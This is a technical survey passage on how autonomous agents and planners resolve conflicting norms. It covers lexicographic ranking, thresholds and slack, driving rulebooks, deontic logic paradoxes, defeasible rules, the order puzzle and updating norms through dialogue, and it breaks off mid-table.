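The same sensitivity appears even when nothing is uncertain, if violations come in degrees. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* gives an example in which two trajectories have costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number belongs to the more important norm. A strict ranking prefers the first trajectory because its cost on the more important norm is 0.001 lower, even though its cost on the other norm is 98 higher.

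### Thresholds, slack and fewer ranks

A designer can set a threshold, such as a 1 percent chance of injury, and let the agent turn to its lesser norms once it meets that threshold. Both plans meet it, so the agent chooses A. However, the agent then has no reason to reduce the risk further. It would accept a 0.99 percent chance of injury rather than none if doing so avoided one trivial violation. The designer can only partly prevent this, for example by giving the remaining risk a weight alongside the lesser norms.

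Thresholds can also make the best policy random. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 percent, and the robot can take a fast route with a 1 percent risk or a slow route that has no risk but misses a deadline. Choosing between them by coin toss gives a risk of 0.5 percent and misses the deadline only half the time. If the robot then injured someone, it would have to explain that it had chosen the route at random. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that, under its assumptions, a ranked list of rewards always has a policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. Planning with thresholds does not guarantee that such a policy exists.

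Computing the policy can also take a long time. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) gives an algorithm for meeting several probability thresholds together with a condition that must hold on every trajectory. It takes time exponential in the size of the MDP because it computes the exact trade-offs between the objectives. Strict rankings can require a lot of memory. According to *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020), an agent with n ranked objectives and an opponent may need 2ⁿ − 1 memory states, or 1,023 for ten objectives, although it never needs to act at random.

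Permitted slack means treating small differences as ties. With a slack of 0.01 percentage points, the injury risks of plans A and B count as equal, and the agent chooses A because it breaks no lesser norms. However, comparing plans this way can produce a cycle. For example, three plans might have risks of 1.000, 1.008 and 1.016 percent, with each riskier plan breaking fewer lesser norms. The second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, because each pair's risks count as tied. But the first beats the third, since their risks differ by more than 0.01 points, so there is no best plan.

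Measuring slack from the lowest achievable risk removes this circle. The agent keeps only the plans with a risk of at most 1.010 percent, the first two, and chooses the second. But if it replans after every step and uses the full slack each time, the extra risk can add up to one percentage point over 100 steps.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* removes the circle in another way, by sorting violations of each norm into fixed intervals by size. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall into the same interval, and exceeding it by 10 km/h into a higher one. When two trajectories share an interval, the planner compares them on a lower-ranked norm, which can reverse the order that a strict comparison would give them. Two nearly equal violations on either side of a boundary still count as different, so the oversensitivity remains there.

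In simulations with eight norms, using more intervals brought the results closer to the strict ranking. This was the aim of the test, but the intervals were supposed to soften the strict ranking, so the results don't show how wide an interval should be.

Finally, a designer can use fewer ranks. If the theft ban and the fetching norm have the same priority and weights of 1,000 and 1, the robot buys the watch whenever the chance of an unnoticed payment failure is below 0.1 percent. But the designer is then back to choosing weights, and enough unfetched items can justify a theft. The objection also still applies to any norms in separate ranks.

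### Leaving some norms unranked

So far, every pair of norms has had either an exchange rate or a strict order. Sometimes a designer has no grounds for either. Gasparini and colleagues let the designer leave such pairs unranked. In their main example, a drone and a helicopter guard a harbour under five norms, three of which are violated in the following ways:

- Most severe: nobody intercepts an unauthorised boat.
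- Less severe: neither aircraft monitors the area.
- Least severe: the drone reveals its location.

A fourth norm requires the drone to do the monitoring, even if the helicopter could do it. Breaking this norm is among the least severe violations and is not ranked against revealing the drone's location. The fifth norm requires a report if nobody intercepts the boat. Failing to report is more severe than every other violation except failing to intercept, against which it is not ranked.

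One state is better than another if it meets two conditions:

1. It obeys at least one norm that the other state breaks.
2. For every norm that it breaks and the other state obeys, it obeys a more severe norm that the other state breaks.

If the drone intercepts the boat while the helicopter monitors the area, it breaks the two least severe norms, its duty to monitor and the norm against revealing its location. If the drone keeps monitoring and the team only reports the boat, the team breaks only the duty to intercept. The first state is better even though it breaks more norms, because the duty to intercept is more severe than either of the norms broken in that state. But if one state breaks only the drone's monitoring duty and another breaks only the norm against revealing its location, neither is better.

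A planner still has to choose between states, so Gasparini and colleagues convert the order into numbered levels. A state is on level 1 if no other state is better than it. Every other state is one level below the lowest state that is better than it. The harbour states fall into 15 levels, and the two states that each break only one of the least severe norms share level 2.

This conversion can restore the counting that Gasparini and colleagues reject. Suppose three norms are unranked relative to one another. A state that breaks only the third and a state that breaks the first two are incomparable under the two conditions. Yet the conversion puts the first state on level 2 and the second on level 3, only because the second contains more violations. The harbour example avoids this problem because its unranked norms come in pairs.

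*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to automated driving. Each rule in a rulebook assigns a number to a trajectory, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. A trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, y violates some higher-ranked rule more than x does. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, this becomes ordinary lexicographic comparison.

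In one example, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and length lowest. The rules about the lane and the distance to the obstacle rank between them, but are unranked relative to each other. Trajectories b, c and d are then all better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b is incomparable with both c and d. This differs from a tie, because if b were as good as both of them, c and d would be equally good.

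Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as freedom for the car's developers. A regulator can publish an incomplete rulebook, and developers can refine it until it gives the planner a complete order. If they rank staying in the lane above keeping a distance, b is best, and with the opposite ranking, c is best.

Three kinds of change provably preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, combining rules of equal rank into one (for instance, as a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn existing preferences, so a convention that ranks the newest norm highest may not preserve them.

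Rulebooks can still contain questionable rankings. In another example, the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle and be at fault. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Under a strict ranking, however, it would also choose a deadly collision caused by someone else over a minor one that was its own fault. Their definition compares single outcomes and doesn't cover risks, which *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses.

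### Minimum-violation planning

In robotics, minimum-violation planning is the search for a trajectory that breaks the rules as little as possible. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as a way to formally justify some violations when the rules are not equally important. Early work includes the weighted planner of Tůmová and colleagues. Reyes Castro and colleagues combined weights with a ranking. They first minimised how unsafe a car's trajectory was and then, among the safest trajectories, minimised an ordinary cost function.

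The standard method for a strict ranking solves one optimization problem per norm. It minimizes the objective for the most important norm, fixes that minimum as a constraint, and moves on to the next norm. With 12 norms, the planner solves 12 problems, each with more constraints than the last.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* combines the ranked norms into a single optimization problem. Its intervals give each norm a whole-number penalty with a known maximum, so suitable weights can reproduce the ranking exactly. In its overtaking example, the maximum penalties are 1 for colliding, 6 for making too little progress and 3 for leaving the lane, and the weights are 32, 4 and 1 respectively. Even the worst trajectory without a collision has a total penalty of 6 · 4 + 3 = 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. Passing a broken-down car and returning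 to the lane has a total penalty of 5, compared with 20 for staying behind it.

The full planner has 12 norms, including collision avoidance, making way for ambulances, staying in the lane and keeping to a schedule. The largest weight is 2⁵¹, or about 2 quadrillion. In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, while the standard method took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a plan in 51.3 percent of scenarios. Both methods used the same sampling program, which enforced the constraints by discarding every sample that broke them. A program designed to handle constraints might have failed less often.

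The planner is too slow for real driving, because it takes 0.38 seconds and the simulated car needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds. It also records only whether a collision happens, although it could use more intervals to distinguish levels of severity. If a collision is unavoidable, the collision norm therefore doesn't favor a milder one. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies, so that the car would at least slow down.

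Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, give up strict ranking to gain speed. They sort nine families of driving rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and give each tier a much larger weight than the one below. Their planner replans ten times a second. Like the other planner, it looks three seconds ahead, but it took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104 to compute each plan.

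The weights only favour the higher tiers, as Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge, so a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a safety violation. Small violations are especially easy to outweigh because the planner squares their size. With weights of 10,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, for example, a safety violation of size 0.01 adds a penalty of 10,000 · 0.01² = 1, the same as a comfort violation of size 1. A penalty proportional to the violation would avoid this above a certain weight, but the squared penalty made the solver more reliable.

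The planner also counts only the largest violation in each tier at each step. When the car is too close to another vehicle, it can also leave the road by the same numerical amount without increasing the penalty. Rules with a "for all" variable have the same weakness.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in 150 scenarios based on recorded traffic. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But an average lets better compliance with one rule offset worse compliance with another, which is the kind of trade a ranking is meant to prevent. Compliance was 2.9 points lower for the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points lower for speed limits, mainly in scenarios where the car's path differed most from the human driver's.

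## How do deontic logics decide which norm prevails?

Deontic logic derives what an agent ought to do from the norms and the facts of a situation. A planner that uses weights or priorities instead scores whole trajectories and never derives a statement such as "the robot ought to wait". Conflicting norms need care in deontic logic, because in standard deontic logic (SDL), the best-known system, two conflicting obligations make everything obligatory.

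### How two orders make everything obligatory

Take the porter whose managers disagree about whether the door should be open at noon. Let A stand for "the door is open at noon" and B for anything at all, such as "the porter sets off the fire alarm". Then:

1. O A (the first order).
2. O ¬A (the second order).
3. O(A ∧ ¬A), from 1 and 2 by aggregation: if two things are obligatory, so is their combination.
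4. (A ∧ ¬A) → B, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything.
5. O B, from 3 and 4 by inheritance: if something is obligatory, so is whatever it logically implies.

So the porter ought to set off the fire alarm, and by the same argument he ought not to. Logicians call this normative explosion, or deontic explosion. SDL also has a principle, D, that if A is obligatory, ¬A is not. Lines 1 and 2 contradict D, so in SDL every statement follows from them. Dropping D removes that contradiction, but the five-line argument remains valid.

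Conflicts that arise from circumstances can also explode if inheritance covers whatever the circumstances make necessary. In the choking child example, keeping the lunch promise means not looking after the child. By inheritance, the duty to keep the promise then implies a duty not to look after the child, which contradicts the parent's duty to look after the child.

To stop the derivation, a logician has to weaken aggregation, inheritance or the classical treatment of contradictions, and each choice can also block harmless conclusions. Suppose a robot ought to deliver a parcel to the front door or the back door, and ought not to use the front door. It seems to follow that it ought to use the back door. The usual derivation combines the two obligations by aggregation and then applies inheritance, so a logic that lacks either principle loses this conclusion. Many logics that tolerate contradictions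 lose it as well, because the step from "front or back, and not front" to "back" is invalid in them.

In *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), Lou Goble examined several proposals of this kind, found them all unsatisfactory by three criteria, and introduced a logic of his own. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, describe a family of Goble's logics called DPM, which restrict inheritance to obligations that face no opposing obligation:

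If A logically implies B, then P A → (O A → O B)

Here P A means "A is permitted" and is short for ¬O ¬A. The step from line 3 to line 5 works only if the contradiction A ∧ ¬A is permitted. The DPM logics make every logical truth obligatory and therefore forbid every contradiction, so the derivation stops at line 3.

The restriction also blocks ordinary reasoning. From "you ought to pay and keep the receipt", one cannot derive "you ought to pay" without adding the premise that paying and keeping the receipt is permitted. Strasser and colleagues object that users must work out which permissions are safe to add, and that a wrong guess brings the explosion back. If the norms contain a hidden obligation not to do A, adding P A creates a contradiction. Their own logics treat obligations as free of conflict unless the premises show otherwise, and give the same conclusions as SDL when the premises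 contain no conflict.

Blocking the explosion does not determine which of the two orders the porter should follow. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore distinguish containing a conflict from settling it. For settling it, they state the principle that if φ and ψ conflict and the obligation to do ψ is stronger, the agent is permitted not to do φ.

### Chisholm's four sentences

SDL also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, even when the norms seem to be in perfect order. The standard example is the one about helping neighbours, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave in 1963. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, with g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", it runs:

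1. Jones ought to go: O g.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O ¬t.
4. He does not go: ¬g.

In SDL, sentences 1 and 2 imply O t, while 3 and 4 imply O ¬t, so the set is contradictory. Yet the four sentences sound consistent, and Jones does not seem to face a dilemma. He should have gone, but since he is staying at home, he should not say that he is coming.

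Sentences 2 and 3 have different forms in this translation, so one might try changing either or both. Every combination fails:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | The set is contradictory |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | Sentence 2 follows from 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from 1 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies |

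In the second row, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is true merely because he does not go, which would also make "if he goes, he ought to insult them" true. In the third row, the duty to go already implies both O(¬g → ¬t) and O(¬g → t).

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further fault, the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, you ought to apologise if you break it, and you do break it. Aggregation then yields a single obligation to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

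A common remedy is a two-place obligation operator. O(t/g) means that t is obligatory given g, and it is true if t is true in the best situations where g holds. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, explain that such a logic ranks situations by how far they fall short of the ideal, whereas SDL only separates the ideal ones from the rest. In the best situation, Jones goes and tells his neighbours. Staying at home silently is worse, and staying at home after announcing a visit is worse still. O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g) are both true of this ranking, and neither follows from the other sentences.

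Some logicians instead use separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. Ideally, Jones ought to go and to tell his neighbours he is coming, but given that he will stay at home, he actually ought not to tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action.

Formulas that only describe violations, like those for the merchant and the bandits, avoid the paradox because nobody uses them to derive an obligation.

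### Rules that give way to other rules

Defeasible deontic logic settles conflicts with an explicit ranking of rules. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. A superiority relation, written with >, records which rule wins when two rules have incompatible conclusions. To derive a conclusion, a reasoner has to check two things:

- At least one rule for the conclusion applies, which means that its conditions are facts or earlier conclusions.
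- Every rule against the conclusion either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule that does.

Imagine a hospital delivery robot with two rules, where r₂ > r₁:

- r₁: ⇒ O ¬enter (the robot must not enter the ward).
- r₂: alarm ⇒ P enter (if the alarm sounds, the robot may enter the ward).

When the alarm sounds, the derivation goes as follows:

1. "Alarm" is a fact.
2. r₁ has no condition, so it applies and supports O ¬enter.
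3. r₂ applies because of line 1, and supports P enter.
4. The two conclusions are incompatible, and r₂ > r₁, so r₂ defeats r₁.
5. No other rule opposes P enter, so the robot may enter the ward, and O ¬enter does not follow.

Without the alarm, r₂ does not apply and the ban stands. The logic is therefore nonmonotonic, meaning that learning a new fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Exceptions can also have exceptions. If a rule r₃ forbids entry when the alarm sounds and the ward holds infectious patients, and r₃ > r₂, the ban applies again for that ward.

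If the designer leaves r₁ and r₂ unranked, each blocks the other and neither conclusion follows. The conflict doesn't make every conclusion derivable, but the robot gets no answer about the ward. Someone has to supply the superiority relation, and might base it on each rule's date, authority or specificity.

As with strict priorities, a stronger rule defeats any number of weaker ones. But when a planner breaks an outranked norm, it still records a violation, and it avoids such violations when it can. A defeated rule imposes no obligation at all. When r₂ defeats r₁, the robot has no obligation to stay out, so if it enters during an alarm it has violated nothing and has nothing to put right. A designer should therefore write a case as an exception only if nothing remains to be put right afterwards, and otherwise as a justified violation.

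### A supervisor for a learning agent

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, put a "normative supervisor", a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, inside the control loop of an agent that has already learned its task. They chose this logic because it is expressive, practical to compute with, and easy to update when the norms change.

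At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's state and available actions into facts, derives what the norms require, and removes the actions that break them. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor must find the least bad ones. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) added a technique for counting violations.

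Neufeld and van Berkel, in *Normative Narrator*, use counting in a newer version that also explains the agent's choices. It replaces the theorem prover with answer set programming, a rule language in which a program can draw conclusions from the absence of evidence. For each action a, the program works out everything that would be true and obligatory if the agent took a, and then calculates:

Viol(a) = the number of obligations left unmet + the number of prohibitions broken

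The agent may choose only among the actions with the lowest count. In a second mode, it can take any action during training but receives a punishment for choosing one with a higher count.

Neufeld and van Berkel tested the narrator on a simulated taxi in a region where rain can turn into a hurricane. A taxi with a passenger ought to be at the passenger's destination, and in an emergency it ought to be at a safe place. No taxi can get across town in one step, so each duty has a contrary-to-duty companion: if the taxi is not there, it ought to head there. An explicit permission to be elsewhere in an emergency defeats the duty to the passenger. The results over 100 runs, with average violations per run, were:

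| | Without the narrator | With the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for a safe place | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The taxi obeyed both rules about where to head, the ones it could always act on immediately, but it delivered far fewer passengers. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that it sometimes waited in safety for so long that the simulation ended first.

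The companion rules also show a limit of choosing one action at a time. Given only the duty to be at the shelter, a planner that compares whole trajectories would find the route there, but the supervisor's designer has to add "head there" as a separate norm.

If the designer removes the permission, the two duties conflict when the shelter lies west and the destination east. Driving west breaks three norms, because the taxi is at neither place and is not heading for the destination. Driving east also breaks three. The narrator breaks the tie with a ranking of values that puts safety before duty, so the taxi drives west. The narrator uses this ranking only when the counts are tied, so an action that breaks one grave norm would still prevail over an action that breaks two trivial ones.

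### The order puzzle

Even a complete ranking may not determine what an agent should do. Logicians such as John Horty and Jörg Hansen have studied how ranked norms interact when one norm triggers another. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, compare three procedures on a well-known example, the order puzzle. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers:

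- The Colonel (rank 3): if the heating is on, open the window.
- The Major (rank 2): keep the window closed.
- The Captain (rank 1): turn the heating on.

The greedy procedure repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, provided that it does not contradict an earlier result. At first, nothing requires the heating to be on, so the Colonel's order does not apply. The procedure therefore applies the Major's order, which requires the window to be closed, and then the Captain's, which requires the heating to be on. The condition of the Colonel's order now holds, but the procedure cannot apply the order because it contradicts the earlier requirement that the window be closed.

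Reduction starts with a guess at the final result. It treats every norm whose condition holds under the guess as unconditional, applies these norms from highest priority to lowest, and accepts the guess if the result matches it. If the guess is "heating on, window open", all three norms apply. The Colonel's order opens the window, the Major's order is skipped because it contradicts the Colonel's, and the Captain's order turns on the heating, so the result matches the guess. The guess "heating on, window closed" fails because the same three norms apply and again open the window.

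Optimisation first selects norms from the highest-ranked down, keeping each one that can be added to those already selected without producing a contradiction. It keeps the Colonel's order and the Major's. It rejects the Captain's order because adding it would require turning on the heating and therefore opening the window, which contradicts the Major's order. The only remaining obligation is to keep the window closed.

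A lexicographic planner needs a formula for the Colonel's order. If the formula is "the heating is off or the window is open", the four possible outcomes compare as follows:

| Heating | Window | Colonel (3) | Major (2) | Captain (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Open | Obeyed | Broken | Obeyed |
| On | Closed | Broken | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Off | Open | Obeyed | Broken | Broken |
| Off | Closed | Obeyed | Obeyed | Broken |

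The planner chooses the last row, which breaks only the lowest-ranked order. Optimisation gives the same result, except that it derives no obligation about the heating. So with the same three orders and ranking, the greedy procedure breaks the Colonel's order, reduction breaks the Major's, and optimisation and the planner break the Captain's.

Liao and colleagues trace the difference between the greedy and reduction procedures to how they measure the strength of a chain of norms. The chain for opening the window consists of the Captain's order followed by the Colonel's. If a chain is as strong as its weakest norm, this one has strength 1 and loses to the Major's order, as in the greedy procedure. If only the last norm counts, it has strength 3 and wins, as in reduction. They prove that the greedy procedure corresponds to the weakest-link rule for every complete ranking of norms, and reduction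 to the last-link rule.

Reduction can even accept two incompatible results. Suppose a dinner guest has four norms, from lowest to highest priority: bring wine; do not bring wine; if you bring wine, bring glasses; if you bring glasses, bring wine. This has the same structure as one of Liao and colleagues' abstract examples. The guess "wine and glasses" passes because the wine triggers the norm to bring glasses, and the glasses trigger the highest norm, which requires wine. The guess "no wine" also passes because the two highest norms then do not apply.

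It is not obvious which procedure is right. Under the planner's reading, the Corporal has a reason to leave the heating off so that the Colonel's order never applies. That seems reasonable here, but it may be less so for a shop robot whose highest norm is to give a receipt to any customer who asks. If the robot's printer breaks, a planner may violate lower-ranked norms to stop customers from asking, for example by leaving the till unattended. A designer who does not want this has to forbid it separately or use a procedure that applies a norm only once its condition holds.

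### Obligations that persist over time

None of these procedures has deadlines built in. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) presents DeoTEL, a nonmonotonic logic that combines the operators of LTL with obligation, prohibition and permission. One of its two kinds of negation means that something is false, and the other means that there is no evidence for it. DeoTEL can therefore distinguish an explicit permission from the absence of a ban, a central difficulty in the Privacy Act dispute.

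DeoTEL keeps a weakened form of D. It allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden only if the trajectory settles whether the agent performs it, in which case one of the two norms has been violated. Soldà and colleagues illustrate this with the gentle murder paradox. Killing is forbidden, but anyone who kills must kill gently, and an obligation to kill gently implies an obligation to kill. When someone kills, the prohibition and the obligation to kill can both hold in DeoTEL without explosion.

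Norms with deadlines use a repeater, which carries a formula from each step to the next until a stopping condition is met or another rule cancels it. For a maintenance obligation, the formula is O p, so p is obligatory at every step up to the deadline. For an achievement obligation, the formula makes p obligatory only at the step when the agent does p or the deadline arrives, so the agent fulfils or violates the obligation once.

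Soldà and colleagues use three pandemic rules as an example. A person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until testing negative. If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must report it before testing negative. And while they are breaking quarantine, they must not report that they are in it. Suppose someone tests positive in quarantine, then leaves and never reports:

| Step | What happens | Obligations | Violated |
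|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Positive test, in quarantine | Quarantine | None |
| 1 | Out of quarantine, no report | Quarantine; do not report | Quarantine |
| 2 | Negative test, still out, no report | Quarantine; do not report; report | Quarantine; report |

At step 2, the duty to report falls due while reporting is banned. Not reporting violates the duty, and reporting would have violated the ban, so the total is two violations either way. DeoTEL can represent this dilemma without contradiction, but it has no ranking to settle it. A designer can settle such cases in advance by making an obligation defeasible and adding a permission that overrides it. In another example, people are permitted to leave quarantine during an emergency.

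Soldà and colleagues considered applying O to a whole temporal formula, such as "pay by January". But paying by January implies paying by every later date, so inheritance would turn one duty into endlessly many, and an agent that counts fulfilled or violated obligations could not get a sensible total. With repeaters, only the stated deadline counts. Avoiding such unwanted duties has a drawback, because the logic makes O(p ∨ q) equivalent to O p ∨ O q. An obligation to deliver to the front or the back door becomes an obligation to use one particular door, so the robot can no longer choose freely.

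The benchmarks are temporal versions of standard problems in normative reasoning. Besides dilemmas and exceptions, they include a fine for breaking quarantine that is due by the end of the month, a lockdown whose end cancels existing duties, and definitions such as "quarantine counts as confinement". Soldà and colleagues express all of these in DeoTEL.

This expressive power makes reasoning computationally hard. Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. Soldà and colleagues also identify a fragment for which the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL, so polynomial memory is enough. In this fragment, rules cannot derive a conclusion about the present from a condition on the future, conclusions cannot contain alternatives, and facts cannot support each other in a circle. The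 fragment still covers every example in their paper, as well as classical planning problems whose goals include obligations.

A program can translate this fragment into LTL with only polynomial growth in size, using extra propositions for "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden". An existing LTL tool could then do the reasoning. Soldà and colleagues have not yet implemented DeoTEL, so the benchmarks show what it can express but not how quickly an agent could use it.

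## Should a newer norm override an older one?

Someone has to rank an agent's norms, and the simplest ranking goes by date. In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues gave their shop robot a dialogue system that follows the recency rule: a newly added norm outranks every norm the robot already has. The user can change the robot's norms by talking to it, and never has to choose a weight or a rank. The system responds to a few fixed forms of words:

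| What the user says | What the system does |
|---|---|
| "You must", "you should", "you have to" | Adds a norm that requires something |
| "You mustn't", "you shouldn't", "you can't" | Adds a prohibition |
| "You don't have to" | Removes a requirement |
| "You may", "you can" | Removes a prohibition |
| "Suppose", "let's say" | Works out what the robot would have done under changed norms |
| "Make it so" | Makes the supposed change real |

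In one exchange, the robot went to the store with enough money for only one of the two items the user wanted. The user asks it to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything. It replies that it would have left the store without breaking any rules. When the user says "make it so", the system removes the norm.

In another exchange, the user tells the robot after the trip that it must not leave the store, then asks which rules it broke. The robot lists both leaving the store and failing to bring the watch. The system judges past behaviour by the present norms, so the list includes a rule that did not exist at the time. Lawyers distinguish repealing a law, which normally affects only later conduct, from annulling it, which treats the law as if it had never been valid. Removing a norm from the robot works like annulment, because the system also drops past violations of that norm from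 its list. The system would have to record when each norm came into force to report what the robot did wrong under the rules that applied at the time.

### How the order of teaching changes behaviour

The effect of "you must not leave the store" depends on where it goes in the ranking. The following results are calculations from the planner's definitions, not experiments. The robot starts with a ban on theft ranked above the norm to fetch both items, and the costs in brackets run from the highest-ranked norm to the lowest:

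| Rank of the new norm | Stay inside | Buy one item and leave | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 1) | Stays inside |
| Middle | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | Stays inside |
| Bottom | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | Buys one item and leaves |

The recency rule puts the new norm at the top of the ranking, and the user gets nothing. If the norm is ranked at the bottom instead, it doesn't change what the robot does and only adds an entry to the robot's list of broken rules.

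If a user teaches the same three norms to a robot that has none, the order of teaching determines the whole ranking:

| Order of teaching (the last norm ranks highest) | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Stay, fetch, don't steal | Buys one item and leaves |
| Fetch, stay, don't steal | Stays inside |
| Fetch, don't steal, stay | Stays inside |
| Don't steal, fetch, stay | Stays inside |
| Stay, don't steal, fetch | Buys one item and steals the other |
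| Don't steal, stay, fetch | Buys one item and steals the other |

Only one of the six orderings produces the behaviour the user presumably wants. The last two rows assume norms with costly variables. Under the "for all" norms a user can give by speech, the robot might steal both items.

A user could cause the same problem by repeating an older norm. Kasenberg and colleagues do not describe what happens in this case. If the system adds the norm again at the top of the ranking, repeating "you must leave the store while holding everything" would make a robot that didn't steal before start stealing.

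Adding new norms at the bottom of the ranking would avoid these surprises. Censi and colleagues proved for rulebooks that a rule added below all the others preserves every existing strict preference. But people often give an agent a new norm because they dislike what it is doing, and a norm at the bottom cannot change a choice that the higher norms have already settled. The recency rule makes such corrections effective, but it may also overturn older choices that the user still wanted.

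Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead show the user what it would do with the new norm at different ranks, and ask which behaviour is best. In the store, three possible ranks lead to only two behaviours, so the robot would need to ask only one question, which is whether it should stay inside even if it then brings nothing back.

### Checking a norm before adopting it

"Suppose" lets the user preview one trajectory. *Reasoning about Normative Update*, by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, describes a more general check. Each norm has a condition, a requirement or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. A designer adds a set of norms to a model of the environment and checks whether any trajectory reaches a given state with at most a given number of sanctions.

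The designer can use this to check that good outcomes remain possible without sanctions, and that bad outcomes always incur some minimum sanction. For the shop robot, a designer could check whether it can bring home at least one item without a sanction. It can before the user adds the ban on leaving, but not afterwards, so the designer can find the conflict before the robot sets out. Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm always solves such problems in polynomial time.

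An agent could also decide for itself whether to accept a norm. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) separate this decision from carrying the norm out. At each step, their agent keeps to its usual behaviour if that complies with the norms it has adopted, and otherwise takes any action that does. They show that an agent can comply fully only if its norms do not conflict. Their agent considers only its current state, which saves computation but means it can reach a conflict it could have avoided. It also has no ranking of norms, so a bad decision to adopt one is hard to repair later.

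### Deleting a norm or adding an exception

In the dialogue system, saying "you may" deletes a prohibition, but people often mean something narrower. For example, if the shopkeeper gives the robot the watch as a present, the watch still counts as unpaid goods under the robot's ban on theft, so the user wants to lift the ban for the watch alone. The user can only remove the whole norm, and must state it exactly to do so.

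With the ban deleted, the robot has no reason to pay for the glasses either. With a small penalty for each action, it walks out with both items and pays for neither. An exception inside the norm gives a better result:

⟨o⟩.G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o) ∧ ¬gift(o))

The robot now takes the watch and buys the glasses without violating any norm. The ban still covers everything else in the shop on the robot's next visit.

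*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for institutions that enforce norms, between allowing an exception to a good rule in an unusual case and deleting or amending a rule that is itself wrong. In one example, a driverless taxi breaks the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. The institution should waive the fine and leave the speed limit unchanged. In another, activists post images of breasts on a platform that bans them, in protest that the ban also removes videos about checking for cancer. The paper classifies this as civil disobedience. The platform applies the sanction but also records the protest as evidence that the rule may need to change.

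Deletion also leaves no record of the permission, so the robot cannot tell whether a later ban contradicts it.

### Later, higher or more specific

Legal systems faced this problem long before robots did, and lawyers have three traditional maxims for resolving conflicts between laws:

- *Lex posterior*: the later law overrides the earlier one.
- *Lex superior*: the law from the higher authority overrides the one from the lower authority.
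- *Lex specialis*: the more specific law overrides the more general one.

The recency rule is *lex posterior* on its own. The maxims can disagree, as these invented cases show:

| Conflict | Later | Higher | More specific |
|---|---|---|---|
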